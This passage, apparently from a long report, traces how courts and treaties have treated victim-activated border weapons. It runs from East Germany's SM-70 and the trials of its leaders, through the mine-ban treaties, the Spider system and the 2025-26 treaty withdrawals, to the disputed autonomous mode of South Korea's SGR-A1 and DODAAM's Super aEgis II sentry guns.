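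The rebuilt barriers explain why the GDR no longer needed the devices better than they explain why it chose to remove them. Its guards kept the same orders until the Wall fell in 1989. The minister's complaints about the fence gave the army enough reason to move the SM-70s. Honecker's concern for the country's reputation, and quite possibly for its credit, better explains why they were not reinstalled elsewhere. Frank Mater died almost nine months after the meeting.

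### The leaders in court

In September 1993 the Berlin Regional Court sentenced Kessler to seven and a half years in prison and Fritz Streletz, the council's secretary, to five and a half, for inciting others to kill. It convicted Hans Albrecht, a regional party chief who also sat on the council, as an accessory.

The defendants relied on East German law, which allowed guards to shoot in some circumstances. The Regional Court answered that the wording of that law, the GDR's border act of 1982, required a guard to weigh whether shooting was proportionate, and a mine fires without anyone making that judgment. The California judges in *Ceballos* had made a similar point about a pistol wired to a garage door.

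The court still hesitated to treat the leaders as killers in their own right. It reasoned that the guard at the fence made the final decision to shoot, and that officers could have switched off the mines. In July 1994 the BGH rejected this reasoning on appeal and convicted all three of homicide as indirect perpetrators, people who commit a crime through others. It also raised Albrecht's overall sentence to five years and one month.

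German law normally treats the person who knowingly pulls the trigger as the perpetrator and anyone who persuaded him to do it as an inciter. The BGH made an exception for organisations in which an order from the top leads "almost automatically" to the result. A leader who knows this, exploits subordinates' readiness to obey, and wants the outcome controls the crime, even though the subordinate is also fully guilty. The judges added that a person's responsibility often increases with their distance from the scene.

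The court developed this reasoning with a chain of command in mind, but it applies more easily to a device triggered by a wire. A guard could disobey an order to shoot, and in 1962 Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin, publicly appealed to the guards at the Wall to miss on purpose. Once an officer had left an SM-70 switched on, the order from the top took effect without anyone else having to agree to it.

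Egon Krenz, the GDR's last party leader, was sentenced in 1997 to six and a half years in prison for four fatal shootings by guards. He argued that the council had already decided to remove the mines and automatic devices when he joined it in 1983, so the case against him concerned only shootings by guards. This was true, but it did not help him, because the orders to those guards had stayed in force.

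### What Strasbourg decided

Streletz, Kessler and Krenz challenged their convictions at the European Court of Human Rights. They argued that Germany had violated Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights by punishing them for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. They pointed out that the GDR had never prosecuted them for those acts.

All 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the defendants. The court observed that East German law had promised to preserve life where possible, and that the defendants themselves were largely responsible for the gap between that law and what happened at the border. They therefore could not rely on the practice they had created. Under East Germany's own criminal code, nobody who violated human rights could plead an order as an excuse.

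The judges held that using mines and automatic-fire systems flagrantly infringed the rights in the GDR's constitution, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect". This ruling is narrower than one against all weapons that fire by themselves. In the same sentence, the judges condemned the orders to human guards to "annihilate" border violators. The victims were unarmed, threatened nobody, and wanted only to leave a country that gave most people no legal way out. The court also did not have to decide whether a more selective device, or one guarding against armed intruders, would have been lawful.

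The judges agreed less about lower-ranking defendants. In the case of a former border guard known as K.-H. W., decided the same day, the majority also upheld the conviction. Judge Pellonpää had accepted the leaders' convictions but voted against the majority in this case, and one other judge joined him (Pellonpää, 2001, *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany, Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pellonpää*).

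### The technicians, and who answers for a wire

On 9 November 2004, the fifteenth anniversary of the fall of the Wall, a Berlin court convicted four former military technicians, aged 63 to 71, who had helped develop and maintain the SM-70. The court found them guilty as accessories to four deaths in the 1980s but imposed no punishment, according to Deutsche Welle's *Shooting Germans* (2004). The prosecutor had asked only for a "symbolic conviction", saying that the men were not cold-blooded killers like others in the East German military leadership.

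The Irish Times' *Germans mark 15th year since fall of Berlin Wall* (2004) reports the judge's reasons. The presiding judge, Gabriele Strobel, found that the men knew the devices existed solely to kill people trying to flee. She spared them prison because of their age and the time that had passed. (The newspaper calls them border guards guilty of attempted murder, which fits neither their work nor the deaths in the case.)

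Harald Strunz, who led an umbrella group for victims of the GDR, said the law had "completely failed in its duty". By then German courts had convicted 128 of the 246 people tried over deaths at the border, and most of the trials had ended in suspended sentences or no punishment. These outcomes were lenient, but the courts still held people responsible for deaths caused by automatic weapons.

Because no gunman fired the SM-70, the courts had to consider people who had acted weeks or years before the explosion. The BGH held that a soldier who fixed an SM-70 to the fence acted unlawfully, even under East German law, but it did not examine what each soldier had intended. It said only that the responsible superiors who gave the orders had obviously acted with intent, and it treated those superiors as perpetrators. The council members ranked above these superiors and had received the casualty reports.

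The officer who led the Stasi company that ambushed Gartenschläger escaped conviction. In 2005 the BGH held that his order to arrest or kill had no legal justification. But his men might have fired in self-defence, so the court could not treat the death as the killing he had ordered, and the time limit for punishing the order itself had run out. The self-defence reasoning could never apply to an SM-70, because a device has no life to defend.

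The engineers' responsibility is the hardest to judge. They neither chose the policy nor decided which stretches of fence to arm, and someone else could probably have done their work. The case against them rested on their knowing how the SM-70 would be used, which was easy to prove because it had only one use. The makers of the fence or the floodlights could have said, with some truth, that their products also had innocent uses.

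## Mines, booby-traps and the treaties on victim-activated weapons

Whether a government would break a treaty by hanging SM-70s on its border fence today depends on which treaties it has joined. The CCW's protocol on mines and booby-traps, written in 1980 and revised in 1996, mostly limits how armies may use them. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, or Ottawa Convention, bans anti-personnel mines altogether. The negotiators were thinking mainly of explosives, and a gun that fires by itself fits the treaties' definitions badly.

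### Mines, booby-traps and "other devices"

The original Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), defines a mine as a munition that someone places on the ground or another surface, beneath it or close by, and that is designed to explode in response to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle.

A booby-trap is any device or material made or adapted to kill or injure that "functions unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object", or when someone does something that seems safe. "Other devices" are munitions and devices placed by hand to kill, injure or damage, which work "by remote control or automatically after a lapse of time". Time bombs and roadside bombs set off by radio are examples.

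The 1980 protocol mostly regulates how these weapons are used. Soldiers may not direct them at civilians or place them where the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They must also take feasible precautions and record the minefields they plan in advance. The protocol bans outright only certain booby-traps, such as those attached to corpses, food or children's toys.

Mines kept killing large numbers of civilians, so governments revised the protocol. The UN disarmament office's page *CCW Amended Protocol II* dates the new version to 3 May 1996 and its entry into force to 3 December 1998. The revision kept the definitions of mine and booby-trap almost unchanged but expanded the "other devices" category to include improvised bombs and manual firing. It also defined an anti-personnel mine for the first time, as one "primarily designed" to explode in response to a person. Armies could still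 lay such mines, but long-lasting ones had to be inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitored. Some governments wanted a total ban but could not get one because the CCW works by consensus.

### Who sets the weapon off

Supporters of a total ban then negotiated one outside the CCW. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, reproduced by the UN Mine Action Service, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. It drops the word "primarily", which campaigners had feared would let a manufacturer keep a mine legal by saying that it was mainly for something else.

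Countries that join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The ban therefore also applies in peacetime, and would have covered the mines East Germany laid along its own border to stop its citizens from leaving.

The 1980 rules covered how soldiers used mines, so checking compliance meant examining each minefield and what its commander expected. The 1997 definition is based only on how a mine works, which an inspector can determine in a warehouse. It also identifies why mines kill so many farmers and children, which is that the victim sets off the explosion without anyone checking who it is.

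The convention does not ban mines designed for vehicles, such as anti-tank mines, although these are also victim-activated and a bus can set one off. It exempts them even when they have an anti-handling device, which explodes when a person tampers with the mine.

How a Claymore is triggered determines whether the 1997 convention forbids it. This American weapon, which many armies have copied, is a curved plastic case on short legs, packed with explosive and about 700 steel balls, which it blasts out in one direction. The SM-70 worked on a similar principle. Usually a soldier lies some way behind the Claymore and squeezes a firing handle, connected to it by an electric cable, when the enemy comes into view. Used like this, it isn't an anti-personnel mine under the convention, because the soldier detonates it. The convention forbids connecting it to a tripwire so that the person who walks into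 the wire sets it off.

A soldier who adds a tripwire to a Claymore could argue that the convention's word "designed" excludes it, because the factory designed it to be fired by hand. Canada closed this gap in its own statute, published by Justice Canada, which covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to explode because of a person. It makes more sense to read the convention the same way, since otherwise adding a tripwire would be enough to get round it.

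Amended Protocol II is looser and lets troops use a tripwire-triggered Claymore without a fence for up to 72 hours, as long as the unit that placed it stays close by and soldiers keep civilians out.

The victim-activation test ensures only that somebody has the chance to hold fire. A soldier who panics or doesn't care can still kill a civilian with a hand-fired Claymore.

### Testing three border weapons against the words

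The SM-70 was a mine under both versions of the CCW protocol and an anti-personnel mine under the 1997 convention, because it was a munition hung near the ground that exploded when a person disturbed a wire. Officers could switch it off, but that does not change its classification, because the fugitive set it off while it was live. It was probably not a booby-trap, since hardly anyone would mistake the wires on that fence for harmless objects. East Germany printed Protocol II in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984). The protocol bans directing mines at civilians, as the SM-70 was, but the ban did not apply because East Germany was not at war.

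A remotely fired gun is not a mine, because an operator fires it. But a literal reading of "other devices" could include it, since a crew installs it by hand, it is designed to kill, and it works by remote control. The drafters were almost certainly thinking of bombs, and a court might well say so. Even if the gun did count as one of these devices, it would not be banned, but its owner would have to take feasible precautions and, in a populated area away from the fighting, protect civilians with measures such as signs or fences.

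A gun in autonomous mode is harder to classify. A person's presence sets it off, as with a mine, but the gun fires instead of exploding and remains in place, ready to fire at the next person. It is also hard to treat its cartridges as mines. Each is arguably a small munition whose powder ignites because a person came near, but nobody lays cartridges on the ground for people to explode, and the same argument would turn any gun with an automatic trigger into a mine.

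The definition of a booby-trap comes closer to covering sentry guns because it doesn't require an explosion. The shotgun in *Katko*, the Iowa farmhouse case, would fit if it were used in a war, because somebody had adapted it to injure and opening a bedroom door seems safe. An autonomous gun hidden in a hedge might fit for the same reason. A gun that stands on a tower behind warning signs and shouts before it shoots does not function "unexpectedly", so the precautions that make it less cruel also take it outside the definition. It is not one of the "other devices" either, because it has neither a remote control nor a timer.

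The CCW protocol arguably covers a gun that a person fires remotely, but not the same gun once it can fire without an operator. This gap seems unintended, since no such gun existed when the protocol was written in 1980.

An autonomous gun resembles a mine in that nobody decides about the particular person who is hit. But a mine can lie in a field for decades after a war, while a gun on a tower is easy to see and stops working when the power fails. The convention's preamble mentions the harm mines do "for years after emplacement", so a manufacturer could fairly say that a sentry gun lacks much of what made mines notorious.

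That defence is weakened because the convention bans not only long-lasting mines but also mines that destroy themselves within hours and mines in a fenced strip under constant guard. The negotiators may have refused exceptions because exceptions are hard to police rather than because they objected to the trigger itself, but they still banned the trigger.

### Spider, a minefield with an operator

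The American army's Spider system is something between a minefield and a sentry gun. A 2004 policy required the Pentagon to stop using long-lasting landmines after 2010 and to build self-destruction into their replacements, one of which was Spider. A 2009 report by the Pentagon's weapons testers, *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, describes a field of up to 63 control units, each holding six miniature grenade launchers, so one operator's control station can have as many as 378 launchers.

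Each unit can throw out tripwires. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*, when someone touches a wire, the unit sends an encrypted signal to a soldier at a laptop, who decides what to do, rather than setting off a grenade automatically. The original design also had a "battle override" mode, in which the wires triggered the grenades directly. Defense Industry Daily noted that this mode would be a problem under the Mine Ban Convention, although the United States had never joined it.

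By 2009 the Army had removed the override. Testers found that its removal, together with the system's complexity, reduced a unit's ability "to control and fight a munition field". This is plausible, since one operator might have to answer dozens of alarms at once during an attack. The Army was already paying for a two-year programme to find ways to compensate. It had also sent 66 partial systems to brigades for the war in Afghanistan, so it evidently thought Spider was useful without the override.

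The testers did not say why the Army gave up the mode, and neither of the policy's two instructions, as they summarised them, required a human trigger. The usual explanation is that the Army wanted to keep a person in control. The Army has since used human control to distinguish Spider from landmines, or "victim-activated systems", as reported in C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018). C4ISRNET accepted the distinction only as long as the human stays in the loop and soldiers collect the Spiders afterwards.

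Because the 1997 convention covers what a weapon is designed to do, it matters that the Army removed Spider's override mode and did not just forbid troops to use it. If the override had stayed in the software, critics could have called Spider an anti-personnel mine without showing that anyone had ever switched it on. A similar design rule would suit sentry guns, because outsiders rarely see their settings.

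Spider also suggests that the definitions of a mine and a sentry gun differ little. With the override on, it was a stationary launcher that fired grenades at whoever touched a wire, and people who knew the treaty considered it a mine. A version that fired bullets and used a camera instead of a wire would be a sentry gun in autonomous mode.

### The two countries that built the guns

South Korea and Israel are bound by Amended Protocol II but have not joined the Mine Ban Convention. During the 1997 negotiations, the United States asked for an exception to keep using mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

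Extending the definition of "mine" to cover autonomous guns would therefore change little where sentry guns have been installed. South Korea may lawfully keep real minefields near the DMZ if it marks, fences and monitors them, and an autonomous gun that counted as a mine would presumably fall under similar conditions. North Korea has accepted neither treaty. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found new use of anti-personnel mines there, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

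### Five countries leave the mine ban

No country had withdrawn from the Mine Ban Convention before 2025. Ichikawa (2025), the Japanese diplomat then presiding over the meetings of its members, pointed this out in *Statement by the 22MSP President* when the first three withdrawal notices arrived. Two more followed within eight weeks.

| Country | Gave notice | Left | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
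| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Needs the widest freedom of action to slow an invasion |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No alternative can replace mines combined with other weapons |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would restrict an invader's movement and strengthen deterrence |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Defence needs in a worse security environment |
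| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Russia is arming, so disarmament "cannot be one-sided" |

All five were reacting to Russia, which never joined the convention and has used anti-personnel mines widely in Ukraine. Lithuania gave the most detailed military case in its notice, published as the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It wanted mines to reinforce its lines of physical barriers and to put psychological pressure on enemy troops, "leading to fatigue and reduced discipline". It added that belonging to the treaty had not kept Russian mines out of Ukraine. Latvia stated in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that it had finished destroying its stockpile in 2010.

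The convention's withdrawal clause probably affected the timing. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war by then, it must wait until the war ends. A government that expects an invasion therefore has to leave before one starts. Ukraine was already at war, so it instead declared that it was suspending the convention from 17 July 2025, relying on the general law of treaties, according to the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). The Associated Press reported that the convention does not allow suspension, and that *Landmine Monitor* had found Ukraine using the mines.

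Poland and Finland, two of the states departing from the Ottawa Convention, plan to manufacture millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said his country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026).

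Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, though they are a small share of the membership. Three countries (Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga) joined at around the same time, and 162 remain bound. Who left and why matters more than the number. Countries can most easily keep a ban on a weapon they don't expect to need, and these five left when they thought they might need it. That makes the convention a weaker precedent for the campaigners who want a similar treaty on autonomous weapons.

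The five may still regard victim-activated weapons as dangerous. Estonia acknowledged the "continuing relevance" of the convention's humanitarian aims in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). Lithuania promised to put up fences and warning signs, have soldiers monitor the mines, record where they lie, and clear them as soon as the fighting stops. It also confirmed that it remains bound by Amended Protocol II. Lithuania can now lay anti-personnel mines along its border if it fences and watches them, much as South Korea has been able to since 2001.

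## South Korea's SGR-A1 and its disputed autonomous mode

In 2003 the South Korean government began funding a robot guard for the border with North Korea, so that fewer soldiers would be needed to watch the fences and minefields. Samsung Techwin, a defence and machinery company in the Samsung group, led the work with Korea University, and they had prototypes by 2006. The result, the SGR-A1, is probably the most widely discussed sentry gun. Writers have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether it could fire without a human command and whether it ever stood inside the DMZ. Most of what they have written on either point comes from a few statements made between 2007 and 2010.

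### What the government paid for

The gun was partly an industrial project. In 2003 the government chose intelligent robots as one of ten industries it expected to drive future growth (Journal of Korean Electronics, 2007). In May 2007 the commerce ministry signed an agreement with four robot makers, including Samsung Techwin, and four energy companies that wanted robots to guard their sites. Some of the companies also wanted the robots to detect fires or gas leaks (Journal of Korean Electronics, *사회안전로봇기술개발MoU 체결*, 2007). Samsung therefore had customers besides the army in mind when it advertised its guard robots' abilities.

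The army mainly wanted to save manpower. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, suggested that the robots might let the government greatly shorten young men's compulsory military service, then two years.

The SGR-A1 stood about 1.2 metres tall and weighed 117 kg. It had an infrared camera, a laser to measure distance, and separate cameras for watching, tracking and zooming in. Its software was meant to tell people from animals and other objects. The usual weapon was a Daewoo K3, a 5.56 mm light machine gun, and buyers could add a 40 mm grenade launcher. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* noted in March 2007 that Samsung also advertised an anti-theft alarm. Unattended weapons can be stolen, as Michael Gartenschläger had shown on the East German border.

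By most accounts, the gun could challenge anyone who approached and use voice recognition to check the reply for a password. Without a valid password, it could sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use the machine gun. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay by a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, adds that the gun could recognise someone dropping a weapon and raising their hands. These features may have been added after 2007, when The Register found no sign of speakers, microphones or any way to give a warning. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) lists voice recognition among the gun's systems.

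The password would have protected a returning South Korean patrol, but a North Korean defector would not have known it and would have depended on the software to recognise a surrender in the dark.

### Claimed ranges and the 2007 test

Published ranges for the gun vary by a factor of two. An April 2005 news report, quoted by Slicker in *S. Korea Considers Using Armed Robots Along DMZ* on the technology site Slashdot, gave the robots' expected observation range as 2 km by day and 1 km by night. Later descriptions give 4 km by day and 2 km by night. Velez-Green gives two miles by day and one mile by night (about 3.2 and 1.6 km).

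These are all distances at which the cameras could supposedly spot someone. Velez-Green puts the machine gun's range at 800 metres. Technology sites confused the two ranges. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* described sensors that could "identify and shoot" a target more than two miles away, a distance at which no light machine gun can reliably hit a person. Ubergizmo (2014) used almost the same wording but added "automatically", just after saying that a human operator stayed in control.

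Much less is known about how well the sensors worked. The Register expected the robots to be in place by the end of 2007. But *Humans 1, Technology 0* (Dunnigan, 2008) reports that a year-long test ended that autumn, and that South Korea halted its plan to replace human guards along parts of the DMZ after the sensors failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. Officials then started looking at foreign equipment, probably including Israel's.

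Dunnigan, an American military writer, names no source and never uses the name SGR-A1, although he identifies Samsung as a contractor. His account is still plausible, because the robots did not appear on the border in 2007 as announced, and three years later the defence ministry still described its work there as testing.

If he is right, the results seriously undermined Samsung's claim that the software could pick out real intruders and ignore false alarms. Doing both is hard because a strict threshold for matching a shape to a person reduces false alarms from deer and moving branches, but also makes someone crawling through wet grass more likely to get past. Better sensors help with both problems. *A Study on Operational Concept of Military Guard and Surveillance Robots* (Seo, Lee and Hwang, 2008), written at the Korea Military Academy, recommended highly sensitive sensors for fixed robots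 because weight and power matter less when a machine never moves.

### Could it fire by itself?

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research, is the best-known source of the claim that the SGR-A1 had an autonomous mode. Samsung denied that the gun could fire automatically. The table lists the main statements by date.

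| Date | Statement | Who made it, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting | Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team, in an interview that Velez-Green quotes |
| 2007 | A person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button | Samsung, in a Popular Science article that Velez-Green quotes |
| February 2008 | Korean guard robots can fire by remote control; operators should control warnings and shots, except in areas such as the armistice line | Seo and colleagues, in a survey of existing robots and a proposal for using them |
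| 2008 | A soldier can fire the gun, or the robot can do so in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode" | Lin and colleagues, who cite no source for it |
| 2010 | The robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures" | Huh Kwang-hak, a Samsung spokesman |
| July 2010 | Each robot needs at least two people, an operator and a commander | Stars and Stripes, as Boulanin and Verbruggen report |
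| March 2015 | The conflicting reports leave the matter uncertain | Velez-Green, from published accounts |

Yoo said that a human should make the decision, and Velez-Green inferred that the robot must be capable of making it. But an engineer could say the same thing to explain why his team had left the option out. Velez-Green also lists the roboticist Ronald Arkin as an authority. Arkin did write that the gun had an automatic mode, but he cited Kumagai's article, which is also where Yoo's remark appeared, so his claim is not independent evidence. If Kumagai learned of the mode from Yoo, their interview is the best evidence that it existed, because Yoo knew the design.

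The Cal Poly report is weaker evidence than its frequent use suggests. Lin and colleagues mentioned the gun briefly, in a survey of military robots before a discussion of ethics, and did not describe having seen or tested it. They also wrote that South Korea was already using armed sentry robots when, by Dunnigan's account, it had halted the plan. A line in a brochure might have misled them, since "fully automatic" ordinarily describes a gun that keeps firing while someone holds the trigger, but they added "autonomous", which makes their own meaning clear.

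They also argued that the gun did not need to tell friend from foe, since anyone who entered the DMZ was presumed to be an enemy. That overlooks the South Korean soldiers who go into the zone on duty. Seo and colleagues wrote, however, that a robot working alone would have to distinguish enemies, friendly troops and civilians, and that this would take advances in artificial intelligence.

In the Korean paper, Seo and colleagues call for remote control of warnings and shots "except" in places such as the armistice line, where troops face the enemy. They do not explain the exception. They may have thought a robot there might fire by itself, or they may have expected soldiers on the spot to work the gun. Other Korean planners favoured human control in general terms. Park Yong-woon (2007), of the state defence laboratory, wrote in *국방로봇* ("Defence Robots") that robots would watch or strike while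 people kept command and control. He was writing about military robots as a whole, so this is evidence of the official attitude and not of the gun's software.

Samsung knew whether the gun could fire by itself, but it also had a reason to deny it. Velez-Green argued that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an autonomous mode, and he quoted the campaigner Peter Asaro on the "bad press" that South Korea had received. This motive makes the denial less credible, but the denial is still not evidence that the mode existed. Samsung had also told Popular Science about the key in 2007, six years before the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its smaller competitor DODAAM openly offered an autonomous setting on the Super aEgis II, so at least one Korean company thought it could admit to having one.

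News reports add little evidence. Velez-Green listed the BBC, NBC, The Atlantic and The Verge among the outlets reporting an autonomous function, but he did not say that any of them had examined the gun. *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a web page on border technology, calls the SGR-A1 more a remote weapon station than a robot, but says an army could program it to fire at anyone coming from the north. That is probably true, but an engineer could do the same with almost any motorised gun that has a camera and a computer, so it does not show that Samsung had written such a program.

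The evidence on how soldiers used the gun in 2010 is more consistent. Stars and Stripes described human operators in a command centre, which fits the two-person crew. shikaisi's *South Korea Deploys Killer Robot In DMZ* quoted another news report, which said that an operator who could not identify a possible intruder through the camera or the audio link could order the gun to fire. So a human was in the loop, though under such a rule the operator might fire without knowing who the target was.

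Both sides could be right if an early version had an automatic mode and the trial version did not. The American army removed Spider's override mode in a similar way, but no published document shows that Samsung did the same. The gun's manual or the South Korean army's written requirements would probably resolve the dispute, but neither is public. Velez-Green had no wish to play down the gun's abilities, because he thought a self-firing gun would help deter an invasion, yet he still concluded that no outsider could be sure. It remains unclear whether the software includes an automatic mode, but reports of the 2010 trial point strongly to a human controlling the trigger.

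### Inside the DMZ or behind it

The trial began in June 2010. A defence ministry spokesman told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that the military was testing such robots "along the border". Citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, AFP also reported that the installation was at a guard post in the "central section" of the DMZ. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), also citing Yonhap, put the guard post on the southern side of the zone and reported that the army would deploy the robots along all 250 km if the trial succeeded.

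Stars and Stripes, an American military newspaper, gave a slightly different location. *Machine-gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ* (Summer Wine, 2010), a post on a forum for English teachers in Korea, reproduces the opening of the newspaper's report. According to the report, people in a nearby command centre operated the robots "just outside the southern boundary of the DMZ". Officials would not tell the newspaper how many robots there were or exactly where they stood, but they confirmed that the experiment would run to the end of the year.

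These accounts conflict less than they seem to. South Korea has guard posts inside the zone, south of the demarcation line that runs down the middle, and a separate line of posts, which it calls general outposts or GOPs, along the fence at the southern edge. "Guard post" in an English news report could mean either kind. "Central section" probably refers to the middle of the front from west to east, not the middle of the zone from north to south. Even the phrase in Stars and Stripes could describe either where the guns stood or where the operators sat.

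Boulanin and Verbruggen write more firmly that the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone, "so these systems have never been fielded in the DMZ". The armistice did require both sides to withdraw their forces and equipment, leaving only limited numbers of lightly armed police to keep order. But both Koreas built fortified posts inside the DMZ and kept soldiers in them with machine guns. The South Korean soldiers who patrol there wear "civil police" badges to keep within the letter of the agreement. Both armies have bent the rule for decades, so it does not prove that the SGR-A1 was never fielded in the DMZ.

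The armistice may still have affected the choice of site, since an army that wanted to avoid a complaint would have had good reason to put the gun behind the southern fence or to be vague about its location. But moving the gun back a few metres would not have removed the legal problem, because the armistice also forbids hostile acts into the zone from outside. On balance, the southern edge is the most likely site, mainly because of the Stars and Stripes report.

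Boulanin and Verbruggen also state that the South Korean army tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan. They cite the Stars and Stripes article and a 2012 Gizmodo piece whose headline describes a turret that can kill "from three clicks", or 3 km. DODAAM advertised the same daytime range for the Super aEgis II, so the claim may partly concern that gun. They also mention an allegation that South Korean troops used DODAAM's vehicle-mounted version in Iraq, but say very little public information about it exists. South Korea withdrew its troops from Iraq at the end of 2008, so any trial of the SGR-A1 there must have preceded the one on the Korean border.

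### How a trial became a deployment

Other accounts of the trial changed the facts. The ministry's spokesman had described two robots integrated into a single unit, which cost 400 million won, or about $330,000, according to Yonhap. In *South Korea Border Robots Ready to Kill*, published the next day, Yager (2010) wrote that two killer robots were "patrolling" the border, although a gun on a fixed mount cannot patrol. The price has also caused confusion. If it covered both robots, each cost about $165,000, which is not far from the $200,000 that Ubergizmo and others give for one SGR-A1.

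StrategyPage (2010), a military news site, reported that South Korea had begun installing unmanned guard towers with machine guns along the DMZ. The following April, StrategyPage (2011) identified the turrets as the Super aEgis II, with human operators controlling whether they could fire. The army may have tried both the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, or the site may have confused them. In June 2026, StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) reported that South Korea had installed the towers sixteen years earlier.

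Stilwell, on the website We Are The Mighty, describes the guns as "now deployed in the DMZ" and supports this with remarks that Samsung's spokesman made to Stars and Stripes in 2010. Velez-Green reported in 2015 that several units were operational, without naming a location or a date. These articles mostly repeat the same news from July 2010 rather than report separate sightings of the guns in service.

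The official statements from that month support a much smaller claim, that the army installed an unknown number of guns for a trial of about six months. Neither the defence ministry nor Samsung seems to have published the results. Boulanin and Verbruggen listed the SGR-A1 as retired in 2017, but their discussion of the gun gives no date or reason for its retirement. The reason could have been poor sensors, as in 2007, or the cost, or the armistice, or a better offer from someone else. No public report describes an SGR-A1 firing at a person, but so much of the trial was secret that this is weak evidence that it never happened.

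### What South Korea automated instead

After the Hanwha group bought and renamed Samsung Techwin, the company took two unmanned ground vehicles to the Seoul ADEX arms show, hoping they would patrol the DMZ, according to Shephard Media's *Unmanned tech to patrol DMZ*. The larger one weighed 350 kg and was for surveillance and reconnaissance.

The army, meanwhile, put most of its effort into automated surveillance. In 2008, Seo and colleagues had listed a remote surveillance system for the GOP line, from the security company S1, as an alternative to the armed robots. South Korea later equipped its front-line fence with similar cameras and sensors, which alert soldiers who then investigate. Dominguez and Cazalet, in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, describe a later addition of a camera robot that runs on a rail and software that analyses video and sound.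 The procurement agency used a fast-track process for this addition.

Watching was nearly all of a sentry's work, and these systems already automate it, so automating the firing as well would have saved very few additional hours.

In the newest project, the South Korean company MakinaRocks will build an AI system for GOP operations with two military universities and Inha University, under a contract worth about 4.4 billion won that runs to October 2028. Soldiers who receive an alarm now have to check for themselves which troops and equipment are available and then work out a response. The new software will go beyond detection by combining camera footage, radio traffic and written reports to assess the situation and propose a response. Commanders will still decide what to do, according to VentureSquare's *마키나락스, 국방 특화 AI 플랫폼 기반 지능형 GOP 작전지원체계 사업 수주*.

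This keeps a human in the loop, but a commander with a few seconds and a recommendation on the screen may do little more than approve it. How much the commander decides will depend on what the screen shows and how often the software has been right before. An outsider would find the commander's role at least as hard to judge as the settings of a sentry gun.

The shortage of soldiers that prompted the SGR-A1 has become more pressing. *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall* (Shin, 2026) reported that the defence ministry was considering Hyundai group robots, including the four-legged Spot, for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics, which the ministry described as noncombat roles.

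On 19 October 2026, during its annual audit, the army told parliament's defence committee that it would replace its troop-based guard system with an AI-based one along the general outpost (GOP) line and the coast. Each front-line division will first form a dedicated guard unit, and each corps will then form a brigade to take over border duty, according to Park Su-chan's *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진* (2026). Hwang's *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (2026) links the plan to shrinking manpower.

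The army also wants machines inside the DMZ. On 21 September 2026, a North Korean anti-personnel mine injured three South Korean soldiers during an operation near the demarcation line. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, then proposed sending robots and drones on dangerous missions there. General Xavier Brunson, who commands American forces in Korea, agreed that this could reduce the risk to soldiers but wanted thorough testing first. The South Korean authorities are studying possible problems, such as a robot straying across the line into the North.

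## Super aEgis II and the customers who asked for a human trigger

Samsung denied that the SGR-A1 could fire without a person's command, but DODAAM, a smaller South Korean company, said openly that its own gun, the Super aEgis II, could. DODAAM showed the gun at a robot fair in 2010. In July 2015 its engineers told the BBC that the first version had fired by itself, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they were afraid it would make mistakes. Simon Parkin's resulting article, *Killer Robots: The Soldiers That Never Sleep*, is the best evidence that anyone has built an anti-personnel gun with a working autonomous mode.

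DODAAM grew out of an electronics team that Samsung's aerospace company set up in the 1990s while developing a training jet, according to a company profile in the Korean magazine *항공우주* ("Aerospace"). The aerospace company later became Samsung Techwin, which made the SGR-A1.

### A heavy machine gun and a line on a screen

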